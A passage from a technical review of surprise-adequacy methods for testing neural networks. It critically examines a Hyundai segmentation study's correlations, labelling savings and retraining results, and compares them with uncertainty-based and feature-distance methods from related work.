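Enlarging the grid doesn't add any information. A vehicle of 40 by 40 pixels covers about 25 grid positions, so its 1,600 traces derive from a few dozen vectors. If the algorithm interpolates between neighbouring positions, as such algorithms usually do, a pixel near the edge of the vehicle gets a blend of vehicle and road features, which may look odd for either class. This would affect nearly every pixel of a thin object such as a lane line. Shrinking the labels to the grid instead would have erased many of the thin lines.

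### From sampled pixels to an image score

The training set contains about 2.8 billion pixels, far too many for LSA to handle. Kim and colleagues therefore sampled heavily:

1. They drew 10,000 training images at random and took 100 pixels of each class from every image that contained it. This gave between 265,000 and a million traces per class.
2. From these they drew 10,000 traces per class as the reference set. They fitted a density estimate to them for LSA, and computed their mean and covariance for MDSA.
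3. In each new image, they drew 1,000 pixels from every class that the model predicted there.
4. They scored each of these pixels against the reference set for its predicted class. The mean over a class's pixels is the image's score for that class.
5. For lanes and road markers, they standardised the score of each class in the group, then averaged the standardised scores of the classes that appeared in the image.

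The researchers standardise each score by subtracting the usual value for its class and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose white lines usually score 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and yellow lines usually score 20, with a standard deviation of 5. An image that scores 14 for white and 20 for yellow gets standardised scores of 2 and 0, so its lane score is their average, 1. Averaging the raw scores would have made any image with yellow lines look surprising.

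Taking 100 pixels per class from every image also affects what counts as normal. A distant car that covers a few hundred pixels contributes as many traces to the vehicle reference set as a lorry that fills half the picture. The reference set therefore represents the variety of scenes better than a plain sample of pixels, in which large, close objects would dominate. The averaging in the fourth step is cruder because it can hide a small patch of very surprising pixels. The researchers called it a simplification for immediate industrial use.

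The reference traces are grouped by true class, using the annotators' labels. A new image has no labels, so its pixels have to be grouped by predicted class, which is sometimes wrong. These errors can help. If the model mistakes a shadow for a vehicle, the shadow's pixels are compared with real vehicles and may score high. The errors do harm when the model misses an object. If it labels a parked car as road, the car's pixels count towards the road score, where thousands of ordinary road pixels may outweigh them. If the car was the only vehicle in the picture, the image gets no vehicle score.

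### Correlation with segmentation quality

Kim and colleagues measured segmentation quality by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and labelled regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the regions don't overlap. They computed one IoU per class in each image, so all the vehicles in an image, for example, counted as a single region. If surprise is a good guide to quality, images with high surprise scores should have low IoU, and the rank correlation between the two should be close to −1.

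| Class or group | Test images | LSA and IoU | MDSA and IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,186 | −0.715 | −0.718 |
| Road markers | 1,022 | −0.592 | −0.608 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.639 | −0.556 |
| Lanes | 2,169 | −0.500 | −0.456 |
| Void | 1,058 | −0.214 | −0.224 |

All the correlations have the expected sign, and the one for void is the weakest, as the researchers predicted. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which for MDSA is 52% for road, 37% for road markers, 31% for vehicles, 21% for lanes and 5% for void. The scores therefore help predict segmentation quality, but an image with an ordinary vehicle score can still have badly segmented vehicles.

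The two formulas ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation above 0.98 in every group, and Kim and colleagues concluded that MDSA can replace LSA. MDSA did noticeably worse for vehicles, arguably the most important class for safety, but it was about 220 times faster, scoring 54,980 pixels a second against LSA's 249. An image with five predicted classes needs 5,000 pixel scores, which take 20 seconds with LSA and less than a tenth of a second with MDSA. If every test image had five classes, scoring the whole test set would take about 12 hours with LSA and just over 3 minutes with MDSA, not counting the time to run the model.

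The study doesn't compare its surprise scores with an uncertainty score. Hyundai's model already computes class probabilities for every pixel, so the researchers could have averaged their entropy over each region with very little extra computation. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the activation traces add any information beyond the model's output.

Region size could also explain part of the correlation. If the model draws a square object one pixel too small on every side, the IoU is 0.96 for an object of 100 by 100 pixels but 0.64 for one of 10 by 10. A larger share of a small region also lies along its edge, where the enlarged traces are blends. Small vehicles could therefore have both high surprise and low IoU even if the model handled them no worse than large ones. A tester could check this by ranking the images by the number of pixels predicted as vehicle and comparing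 that ranking with the one from surprise.

The number of images also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because the 2,186 images are video frames and neighbouring frames often show nearly the same scene.

### The most surprising scenes

Kim and colleagues also looked at the images with the highest and lowest 5% of MDSA scores. The high-scoring images tended to show shadows with complicated patterns, several vehicles at once, or strong headlights at night. The low-scoring ones mostly showed bare road. The researchers built a video display that shows the camera image beside the model's segmentation and a heatmap of surprise, so engineers can see which part of a scene raised the score. When labels exist, the display adds them and marks the model's errors.

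An engineer can use these pictures without labels. For example, if night scenes with headlights keep scoring high, the engineer could collect the next batch of driving data after dark. But a scene with several vehicles may score high because it contains more objects and edges, even if such scenes are common in the training data.

The pictures also suggest that lighting could explain the correlations. If the model does worse at night, and night scenes score high, then surprise will correlate with IoU across the whole test set even if it can't tell a good night-time segmentation from a bad one. Surprise would still help people choose which images to label, because it would put night scenes first, but it would be much less useful for choosing among night scenes alone. Kim and colleagues did not report correlations within one lighting condition.

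### Surprise-guided tests on Mars

No other group seems to have repeated the Hyundai study. Weiss and colleagues reproduced part of the earlier work on surprise, but only on MNIST. The closest later use of surprise in segmentation is in Attaoui and Pastore's *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), which tested a model that labels soil, sand, rocks and bedrock in pictures of Mars. The model, developed in a project with the European Space Agency, was trained on 16,064 images and had an average IoU of 0.49 on 966 test images.

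Attaoui and Pastore used surprise to create test images instead of choosing among existing ones. A simulator draws the view from a rover at a given position, and a generative network makes the drawing look like a photograph. A search algorithm then varies the position to find images that differ from one another and that the model probably segments badly. In most applications the simulator can't supply correct labels, so the search needs some other sign of failure. The researchers tried four:

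- whether the prediction changes when the image is flipped
- whether it changes when noise is added
- how much it varies under Monte Carlo dropout
- how surprising the image is

They measured surprise with DSA, using one trace for the whole image. Because a landscape has no single class, they describe DSA as the distance to the nearest training trace, without the usual division by the distance to another class.

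They compared these searches with one guided by correct labels and with random rover positions. In the table, a lower IoU for the generated images means the search found worse failures. Diversity is the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the set. The last two columns give the model's IoU on the real test images after further training on its original data plus the generated images. All figures are medians except in the last column, which gives the IoU that 5% of the test images fall below.

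| Guide for the search | IoU of generated images | Diversity | IoU after retraining | Worst 5% after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 0.44 | 12.94 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 13.01 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 13.37 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Dropout | 0.63 | 12.87 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Correct labels | 0.50 | 12.77 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| None (random) | 0.64 | 5.88 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

Surprise did as well as correct labels at finding failures and clearly better than random positions, but flipping did better than all three. Surprise has a small lead in diversity, and most of its gap to random comes from the search's separate preference for varied images, which all the guided versions share. Before retraining, the median IoU was 0.44 and the worst 5% of images fell below 0.01. Further training on the original images alone raised these figures to 0.47 and 0.17, and including the surprise-guided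 images raised them by only another 0.03 and 0.02.

The formulas are also puzzling, because the search looks for low values but the paper sets the value for surprise equal to DSA itself, which would steer the search towards familiar images. The authors clearly intend the opposite, and the printed formula may leave out an inversion. The dropout formula has the same problem and would favour images on which the model is confident. If the code follows the printed formulas, that could explain why dropout barely beat random positions, but it would also make the good result for surprise hard to interpret.

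### Unfamiliar scans and bad segmentations

Researchers in medical imaging have tested feature distances more directly, by comparing them with rival scores on the same segmentations. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) used six data sets of brain, heart, prostate, lung and kidney scans. In five of these, the test scans differed from the training scans, for example by coming from another hospital or make of scanner. The researchers took features from the middle layer of the segmentation network, averaged them over regions to shorten the vector, and computed the Mahalanobis distance to the training scans. This is very close to MDSA with one trace per scan.

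On most of the data sets, the distance was the best method for recognising scans from a different source, but it was not among the best for recognising bad segmentations. The two tasks differ because the networks segmented some of the unfamiliar scans well and some of the familiar ones badly, especially for kidney tumours and Covid lesions in the lung. The best method throughout was to train five networks and measure how much their segmentations overlap, with less overlap meaning a higher risk of failure. In one kidney scan, however, all five networks marked the same wrong region, so the overlap did not reveal the error.

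In these results, the simplest uncertainty score, entropy averaged over all the pixels, clearly beat a random order only on the heart and prostate scans. Whether it beat the Mahalanobis distance depended heavily on the data set. This suggests that the Hyundai researchers, who did not make this comparison, did not necessarily overlook a better score in plain average entropy.

In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) investigated which features the distance should use, working with scans of the prostate and the hippocampus, a small brain structure. Their features come from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, so the method works even when the tester has no access to the segmentation network. The distance isn't strictly a surprise score, because it is based on DINOv3's response to the scan rather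 than the tested network's.

They built the reference set from training scans with correct outlines of the organ, then scored each new scan using the network's predicted outline. The Hyundai study has the same mismatch, but this method relies on it, because a wrong outline includes the wrong tissue and should look unlike the reference.

To compare scores, the researchers accepted scans one at a time, from safest to riskiest according to each score, and tracked the average error of those accepted so far. The table shows how much this error exceeds that of a perfect ordering, averaged over all stages and multiplied by 100, so lower is better. They ranked the scans from each hospital or data source separately and then averaged the results.

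| Basis of the score | Prostate | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| Whole image, with the predicted region coloured in | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Predicted region only | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Predicted region only, coloured in | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Shape of the predicted region | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Disagreement among five networks | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Matching against labelled scans | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Restricting the features to the predicted region nearly halved the excess error for the prostate, which supports the Hyundai researchers' decision to score each class separately. The region's shape alone worked about as well as the image features. That may not carry over to street scenes, because the visible part of a road or a row of parked cars doesn't have a typical shape the way an organ does. The five prostate test sites had only 86 scans between them, and the 95% interval for the best image-based score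 runs from 1.5 to 4.2.

Joham and colleagues also ranked the scans from all sites together, which made some scores look better than they were. The whole-image score, for instance, improved from 7.3 to 6.6. The average quality of the prostate segmentations ranged from 18 to 89 out of 100 across hospitals, so a score that only distinguishes between hospitals can still do well on the combined list. The difference between day and night could have the same effect in the Hyundai data, and ranking the scenes within each condition would show whether it does.

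### Better distances

Mueller and Hein (2025) later refined the distance itself in *Mahalanobis++*. The usual Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features in each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. They found that these assumptions often fail in image classifiers. The length of the feature vector varies a lot, both between and within classes, and the distance partly reflects that length. Dividing each vector by its length before computing the distance consistently improved the detection of unfamiliar images. Kim and colleagues had already given each class its own covariance, which avoids one of these problems, but variation in length within a class could still distort their scores. This normalization would be easy to add to MDSA.

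Another option is to compare the features at each location in a driving scene with their nearest neighbours in the training data. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) did this and achieved the best results at the time on several tests of finding unfamiliar objects. Features from transformers gave much better distances than features from convolutional networks, the type of network Hyundai used.

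Distances between pixel features can also reduce manual labelling without ranking any images. *Integrating Semi-Supervised and Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses them to revise labels proposed by a model. It compares pixels in doubtful regions with labelled pixels of each class, using a mix of Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance. The closest class can then replace the doubtful label, leaving people fewer labels to correct.

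### Unknown objects on the road

An unknown object, such as a tyre or a pile of stones on the road, is hard for a segmentation model to handle because the model has to give it one of the known classes. For *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues collected 980 test photographs from Indian roads, with labels for 19 known classes and for unknown objects. They measured average precision, which is 100 if every pixel of an unknown object ranks above every ordinary pixel. A random order would score between 2 and 3, since unknown objects cover about 2% of the image area.

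PixOOD, which models the features of individual training pixels, scored 20.3. EAM and RbA, which score whole regions instead of single pixels, reached 77.1 and 75.7. The methods use different segmentation networks, so not all of the gap is due to the scoring. But when the researchers required each method to find 95% of the unknown pixels, PixOOD wrongly flagged fewer of the ordinary ones (39%) than RbA (73%), though more than EAM (6%). All the methods did worse on video from a consumer dashcam, where PixOOD wrongly flagged 57% of ordinary pixels and the other two more than 90%.

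PixOOD and RbA both did much worse when Laskar and colleagues trained the networks on European streets and tested them on the Indian photographs. PixOOD's average precision fell from 20.3 to 11.4 and RbA's from 75.7 to 43.3. A score that responds to unfamiliar streets as well as unfamiliar objects is poor at locating the objects, though it may still help a tester identify whole images worth labelling.

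Object detectors draw a box around each object instead of classifying every pixel. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features that detectors compute for each box could be used to pick out objects of types absent from the training data. They scored the features by Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and similar measures. For detectors trained on driving scenes and tested on very different pictures, these scores identified about 9% of the unknown objects, compared with about 3% for scores based on the detector's output. The researchers couldn't compute feature distances for YOLOv8, a widely used detector, because its features don't belong to individual boxes.

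The figures are so low mainly because the detectors usually drew no box around the unknown object, which left nothing to score. In an older benchmark that Montoya and colleagues examined, a detector trained on driving scenes found nothing in 59% of the pictures from one source. Earlier evaluations excluded these pictures, which made the detectors look safer than they were. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would produce more boxes to score, but also more false ones. A segmentation model, by contrast, gives every pixel a class, so an object it overlooks still affects the score of the class its pixels were given.

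## What the Hyundai study saved in labelling and gained in retraining

Kim and colleagues showed that surprising images tend to be badly segmented. They then used the surprise scores to estimate how many of Hyundai's test images could go unlabelled and to check whether surprising images make better training data.

### Skipping the least surprising images

The researchers simulated evaluating the model with fewer labelled images. The tester ranks the test images by MDSA, leaves the *x*% with the lowest scores unlabelled, and accepts the model's segmentation of them as correct, giving each an IoU of 1. All 2,186 test images already had labels, so the researchers could calculate how much error this hid at each value of *x*.

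They measured the hidden error as the average of 1 − IoU over the skipped images, and as the share of skipped images whose IoU for a class falls below a limit, set at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn. Both are useful because very different errors can produce the same average. If ten skipped images have an average error of 0.1, the model may have drawn every vehicle slightly wrong, so that each image has an IoU of 0.9, or it may have segmented nine images perfectly and missed the only vehicle in the tenth.

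When 40% of the images were skipped, the average hidden error for vehicles was 0.1. When up to 50% were skipped, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markers. For road markers, the share was 5% when 55% of the images were skipped. Kim and colleagues concluded that testers can save 30–50% of the labelling cost with a negligible effect on the evaluation.

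The 5% figure depends on the most lenient of the five limits. A model that finds a whole vehicle but also marks an equal area of road as vehicle gets an IoU of 0.5, so it just passes. All the curves rise as the limit tightens. The average vehicle IoU of 0.9 among the skipped images suggests many of them would fail the strictest limit. A tester who needs accurate outlines, for example to measure the distance to a lane line, can't rely on the 50% saving.

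Even the strictest limit can miss a serious error, because the study computes one IoU for all the vehicles in an image. If the model segments a lorry of 10,000 pixels perfectly but misses a distant car of 400 pixels, the image's vehicle IoU is still 0.96. The curves may also leave out some of the worst failures, because an image in which the model finds no vehicle cannot be ranked by vehicle surprise.

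Another difficulty is that the study gives a separate curve for each class, while annotators usually label whole images. To skip an image, the tester would want low scores for vehicles, lanes and road markers. Among images that contain all three, half would be in the lower half of every ranking if the rankings agreed perfectly, but only one in eight if they were unrelated. A tester who pays per labelled segment could instead skip the familiar lanes in an image and still pay for a surprising vehicle.

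### The effect on the measured IoU

Treating skipped images as perfect makes the model look better than it is. If 40% of the vehicle images go unlabelled and their average error is 0.1, the reported average IoU is too high by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the labelled 60% have an average IoU of 0.65, the true average is 0.75, but the tester reports 0.79.

An error of 0.04 matters when engineers compare versions of a model, because adding up to 5,025 images in the retraining experiment below raised the IoU for vehicle bodies by only 0.04 to 0.06.

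Random sampling would give a better estimate of the average IoU for the same labelling cost. The test set has 972 images with vehicles, so skipping 40% leaves 583 to label. IoU lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. The average from 583 randomly chosen images would therefore have a standard error of at most about 0.02, and probably much less. It also wouldn't be biased upward.

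The tester can also correct the inflated average by labelling a few randomly chosen images from the skipped group and using their average IoU in place of 1. If IoU in that group has a standard deviation of 0.15, the tester could estimate the group's average to within about 0.02 from 50 labelled images. Since the group makes up 40% of the test set, this would add less than 0.01 to the uncertainty of the overall figure.

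### How many failures stay hidden

Skipping half of the 972 vehicle images would miss up to 24 with an IoU below 0.5, which is 5% of the 486 skipped. Kim and colleagues don't state how many such images the whole test set contains, so it is unclear whether this is a good result.

If 20% of the vehicle images were bad, there would be 194 of them, and the labelled half would contain at least 170, or 88%. If only 6% were bad, there would be 58, and the labelled half might contain just 34, or 59%. A random half would contain about 50% of the bad images in either case. The correlations between surprise and IoU suggest that MDSA does better than random skipping, but the study doesn't report a random baseline, so the size of the advantage is unknown. It also doesn't report a baseline that skips images by uncertainty score.

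The saving was also calculated in hindsight. A tester with a new, unlabelled test set can rank the images but can't see the curve that shows how many to skip. Kim and colleagues suggest a pilot study, and even a small one would help. If a tester labels 59 randomly chosen images from the low-surprise half and finds no failures, the failure rate in that half is below 5% with 95% confidence. If even one image fails, the tester would need to label more images or skip fewer.

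Such spot checks are important because the skipping rule consistently misses one kind of error. If a model has learned to segment a common type of scene badly, new images of that scene will produce familiar activations, so the rule will skip them and the evaluation will count the faulty segmentations as perfect.

### What the saving is worth

Hyundai keeps its labelling costs confidential, so Kim and colleagues used Google Cloud's price of 87 cents per unit (one segment labelled by one worker). After the first 50,000 units in a month, the price fell to 85 cents. The table applies those prices to the 2,186 test images, with three workers per image, assuming all the images go to the service in one month.

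| | 5 segments per image | 10 segments per image |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 32,790 | 65,580 |
| Cost of labelling every image | $28,500 | $56,700 |
| Saved by skipping 40% | $11,400 | $22,500 |
| Saved by skipping 50% | $14,300 | $28,200 |

These savings are probably overestimated, because the calculation assumes that skipped images cost as much to label as the others. The least surprising images mostly showed bare road, so they probably have fewer segments to label. If the skipped 40% had five segments each and the rest had ten, skipping them would save 25% of the cost instead of 40%.

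The saving also applies only to evaluation. The 16,549 training images need labels too, so skipping 40% of the test images avoids labelling 874 of the data set's 18,735 images, or about 5%. The saving would matter more to a team that keeps testing a finished model on newly recorded drives.

The 2020 prices are no longer available. Google Cloud shut down its two data-labelling services in October 2024 and January 2025 and now refers customers to partner companies. Amazon has closed its equivalent, SageMaker Ground Truth, to new customers, according to AWS's *Input Data Quotas*. Existing customers pay for each reviewed image, plus either a charge for each labeller or a price set by an outside vendor, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing*. AWS still recommends using several labellers per image.

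The labelling company BasicAI gives a range of 5 cents to 3 dollars per segmentation mask for driving data. With one labeller and five to ten masks per image, labelling the Hyundai test set would cost about 550 to 65,600 dollars. That range is too wide to help much in deciding whether to skip images. BasicAI recommends pricing a representative pilot, because the time per mask depends on small objects, holes, the number of classes and how exact the outlines must be.

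Automatic labelling reduces the savings from skipping images. AWS's *Auto-segmenting objects when performing semantic segmentation labeling with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* advertises savings of up to 70% from a model that learns from human labels and then labels more images itself. At 70%, labelling the whole Hyundai test set would cost 8,600 to 17,000 dollars, and skipping 40% of it would save 3,400 to 6,800. The two savings probably also overlap, since an automatic labeller is likely to do best on the ordinary scenes that a surprise ranking would skip.

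Machine-made labels are risky in a test set because the labelling model may make the same mistakes as the model being tested. The Hyundai procedure is an extreme case, since it uses the tested model's own output as the label. Labels from a different model could at least differ from that output and reveal some of the errors.

### Predicting IoU from the model's output

A tester could instead estimate the IoU of each unlabelled segmentation from the model's output probabilities. In 2020, the same year as the Hyundai study, Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues at the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen described a method for doing this, called MetaSeg, in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*.

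MetaSeg treats each connected region of one predicted class as a separate segment. It averages several per-pixel uncertainty scores over each segment, including entropy and the gap between the two most probable classes. It also divides the segment's area by the length of its boundary to measure shape. A linear regression, fitted to segments with known labels, then predicts each segment's IoU from these numbers.

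Rottmann and colleagues tested this with two networks on Cityscapes street scenes, using 80% of the segments for fitting and 20% for testing. The table compares the full set of measures with average entropy alone. R² is the share of variation in IoU that the predictions account for, and the error is a standard deviation in IoU.

| Network | R², entropy alone | R², all measures | Error, entropy alone | Error, all measures |
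|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception65 | 49% | 75% | 0.259 | 0.182 |
| MobilenetV2 | 49% | 81% | 0.215 | 0.130 |

The corresponding Hyundai figures for surprise were 52% for road but only 31% for vehicles. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Rottmann and colleagues scored individual segments on different data, and the Hyundai correlations are between rankings. Still, entropy alone did well enough in Rottmann and colleagues' tests that the Hyundai study should have included it.

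MetaSeg needs labelled images to fit its regression, while surprise needs only the training data. But a stronger network can produce most of those labels. In a second test, Rottmann and colleagues used video from the KITTI driving data set, followed segments across frames and tried more flexible regression methods. The best R² was 87.5%, and it still reached 86.9% when they fitted the predictor entirely to labels from a stronger network. The evaluation used human labels, but only 142 frames had them, and each run tested on about 28 of those.

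A predicted IoU would fit easily into the Hyundai procedure. The tester could skip the images with the highest predictions and record the predicted value for each instead of an IoU of 1. This should remove much of the inflation if the predictor works on the new images. The tester could also easily add MDSA to the regression to see whether activations improve on the output probabilities.

MetaSeg can't score an object that the model misses, because there is no predicted segment to measure. Segmentation models normally give each pixel the most probable class, which favours classes that cover large areas. To address this separately, Rottmann and colleagues propose dividing each class's probability by how common the class is, so that a few pixels can be labelled pedestrian even when road is more probable. MetaSeg could then help identify which of the extra segments are false.

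*Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling* (2025) describes another way to estimate segmentation quality without labels, a medical-imaging method called reverse classification accuracy. The method trains a new segmentation model with the predicted outline as its label, then treats the new model's accuracy as a sign of the outline's quality. The paper notes that the field still lacks robust benchmarks for comparing such methods.

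Newer systems can generate the estimate as text. The model in *Audit After Segmentation* (2026) takes a video frame and a proposed outline of an object described in words, and writes the outline's IoU as a number. A separate linear layer that outputs the number directly was much more accurate for outlines of entirely the wrong object, whose IoU is 0, but it seems to have been less suited to partly correct outlines.

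### Surprise against uncertainty on classifiers

The most thorough comparison of surprise with uncertainty scores covers only classifiers. Weiss and Tonella trained 100 networks for each of four tasks in their replication study, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*. Three tasks were to classify images (handwritten digits, clothing, and small photographs of animals and vehicles), and the fourth was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. They tested each network on ordinary inputs and on a mixture of ordinary and damaged ones. The damaged images had noise or blur, and the damaged reviews had typing errors or bad word substitutions.

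They used damaged inputs because adversarial examples would have given uncertainty scores an unfair advantage. An attacker usually changes an image just enough to give a wrong class the highest probability. The right class then keeps a high probability too, which any measure of uncertainty in the output will detect.

The table shows how early each ordering places the wrong predictions, on a scale where a random order scores about 50. Top probability is a simple uncertainty score, equal to 1 minus the probability of the predicted class. LSA and MDSA use a separate reference set for each predicted class.

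| Task and inputs | DSA | LSA | MDSA | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 92.5 | 87.5 | 89.9 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Digits, with damage | 69.7 | 65.1 | 68.6 | 88.1 | 87.3 |
| Clothing, ordinary | 76.7 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Clothing, with damage | 71.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| Photographs, ordinary | 61.2 | 49.8 | 56.1 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| Photographs, with damage | 57.9 | 47.3 | 53.0 | 68.8 | 69.0 |
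| Reviews, ordinary | 66.2 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Reviews, with damage | 65.2 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 68.9 | 68.9 |

Both uncertainty scores beat all three surprise formulas in every row. MDSA, the formula behind the Hyundai savings, averages 66 over the eight rows, while entropy averages 78. Weiss and Tonella ranked these inputs directly by surprise score, so their results are better evidence than those Li and colleagues obtained from surprise coverage. Direct ranking often did better than coverage.

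Uncertainty scores might also beat surprise in segmentation, since segmentation classifies pixels. But the Hyundai procedure combines many pixel scores into one, and a score that works well for single inputs may not work well when averaged. In the medical scans that Zenk and colleagues tested, ranking by average pixel entropy was often no better than a random order.

A more recent comparison includes stronger competing methods. In *MetaSel*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuned image classifiers, which are existing networks trained further on a smaller set of images from a new setting. The new settings were artificial, such as added noise or changed brightness. MetaSel trains a small extra network to predict which images the fine-tuned classifier will get wrong. This network's inputs are the raw class scores of the original and fine-tuned networks, the differences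 between those scores, whether the two networks chose the same class, and a measure of how familiar the image is to each.

The researchers compared MetaSel with ten other methods, including DSA, LSA and MDSA, on 68 fine-tuned networks. Each method selected 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the test images. MetaSel found the most errors or tied for the most in all 92 combinations of network and selection size with medium damage, and none of the surprise formulas came second.

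A method that combines an uncertainty score with disagreement among five extra networks ranked second in 43 of the 92 cases, more often than any other method. DATIS was next, ranking second in 27. Like MDSA, it measures distances between activations, but it also uses the correct labels of the nearest training images. An image gets a high score if those labels support a different class from the one the network predicted. Activation distances can therefore help find errors, but DATIS uses them to check the prediction, while MDSA only measures how unusual the activations are.

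MetaSel relies on class scores, so it doesn't work for regression without changes. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested it only on image classification. A carmaker that regularly retrains its segmentation model could also compare two versions of its network, and have annotators start with the regions that the old and new versions label differently.

### Ten retrainings

The second Hyundai experiment tested whether surprise scores can be used to select good training images. Kim and colleagues used a later collection of 70,532 labelled images and kept 10,000 for testing. They drew a base training set of 16,750 at random from the rest. From the images still left, they took the 24,898 with more than 1,000 vehicle pixels and computed their surprise scores.

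They then made nine enlarged training sets by adding 1,675, 3,375 or 5,025 of these images to the base set. The added images came from the most surprising 30%, from the least surprising 30%, or at random from all 24,898. The researchers trained one model on each enlarged set and one on the base set alone. The table shows average IoU on the 10,000 test images, with the best result for each class and size in bold.

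| Class and images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bodies, none | 0.3831 | 0.3831 | 0.3831 |
| Vehicle bodies, 1,675 | **0.4329** | 0.4305 | 0.4246 |
| Vehicle bodies, 3,375 | 0.4253 | **0.4397** | 0.4269 |
| Vehicle bodies, 5,025 | 0.4392 | 0.4359 | **0.4417** |
| Wheels, none | 0.3640 | 0.3640 | 0.3640 |
| Wheels, 1,675 | **0.4175** | 0.4158 | 0.4132 |
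| Wheels, 3,375 | 0.4125 | **0.4242** | 0.4160 |
| Wheels, 5,025 | 0.4250 | 0.4217 | **0.4302** |

Every addition of images raised the IoU for vehicle bodies, by between 0.042 and 0.059. The choice of images mattered much less, and the gap between the best and worst choice was never more than 0.015. High-surprise images did best in the smallest addition, low-surprise images in the middle one and randomly chosen images in the largest. Averaged over the three sizes, low-surprise images did slightly better than the other two kinds for both bodies and wheels.

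Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that surprising images help most when the engineers can add only a few. Their evidence is a lead of 0.002 over low surprise and 0.008 over random choice, from one training run each. Chance differences between runs could easily be that large. For instance, the high-surprise model with 3,375 added images scored 0.008 lower for vehicle bodies than the one with 1,675. More data of the same kind would be unlikely to do harm, so the drop probably reflects chance variation. The wheel results follow the same order but don't confirm it independently, because they come from the same ten models.

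The overall gain doesn't show that surprise helps either, since even the random additions contained only images with plenty of vehicle pixels. Kim and colleagues did not test adding images drawn from all those remaining, so the gain could come from more vehicles or just from more data. They also used the human labels to find images with enough vehicle pixels. An engineer choosing what to label would have to rely on the model's predictions, which would leave out images where the model missed the vehicles.

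Choosing images by surprise alone can also produce a repetitive set. If headlights at night give high scores, the most surprising video frames may include hundreds of nearly identical night scenes. Kim and colleagues suggest combining surprise with a measure of how much the added images differ from one another, but they didn't test this.

The cost depended more on how many images were labelled than on how they were chosen. At the 2020 prices, labelling 1,675 images would cost $21,900 to $43,700, and labelling 5,025 would cost $65,100 to $129,100. When images were chosen at random, retraining on the first 1,675 raised the IoU for vehicle bodies by 0.042, and adding the next 3,350 raised it by only another 0.017. An engineer could save more by checking the model after each batch and stopping when the gains become small.

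The low IoU values are also a reason to doubt that the earlier savings figures apply to a new model. On the first data set, the 40% of vehicle images with the lowest surprise had an average IoU of 0.9. If the same were true of the base model here, the other 60% would have to average only 0.04 for the overall average to be 0.38. That seems very unlikely, although the second data set labels vehicle bodies and wheels separately, and its average may include images without vehicles. A tester should therefore run a new pilot for each data set and model before deciding how many images to skip.

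Weiss and Tonella's retraining results are more reliable because they average over 100 runs, although they again cover only classifiers. Weiss and Tonella retrained each network with extra inputs chosen by various scores and compared its accuracy with that achieved by retraining on randomly chosen inputs. The table shows their results for test sets that included damaged inputs. The last three columns give the further gain over random choice, in percentage points.

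| Task | Before retraining | After random choice | DSA | MDSA | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.68% | 95.52% | +0.80 | +0.04 | +0.90 |
| Clothing | 72.17% | 75.20% | +1.41 | +0.64 | +1.44 |
| Photographs | 64.74% | 65.66% | +0.38 | +0.36 | +0.42 |
| Reviews | 80.28% | 81.45% | +0.48 | +0.47 | +0.38 |

In every task, retraining on randomly chosen data brought a larger gain than the extra gain from selecting data by any of these scores. DSA did about as well as the uncertainty scores (no significant difference), even though it was worse at finding errors. MDSA helped less on the digits and clothing. On the film reviews, both surprise formulas did slightly better than top probability.

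## Question answering with BiDAF on SQuAD

Weiss and Tonella's experiments included text, in the form of film reviews, but the task was still classification. In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Question Answering*, Kim and Yoo (2020) applied surprise scores to a network that finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. Their paper and the Hyundai study, both from 2020, introduced MDSA. The first author is Seah Kim, not the Jinhan Kim of the steering and Hyundai studies, but Shin Yoo worked on all of them.

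The questions come from version 1.1 of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Crowd workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the answer to each question is a span of words in its paragraph. Kim and Yoo used the traces of all 87,599 training questions as the reference set and scored 10,570 test questions. To check an answer that has no label, a person has to read both the paragraph and the question, so ranking the wrong answers first would save a lot of reading.

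### The attention-flow layer

The network is BiDAF, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) described in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. It has six layers. The first three turn each word of the paragraph and the question into a vector that reflects its spelling, its usual meaning and the words around it. The fourth, the attention-flow layer, combines the two texts. The last two use the result to give each word in the paragraph a probability of starting the answer and a probability of ending it.

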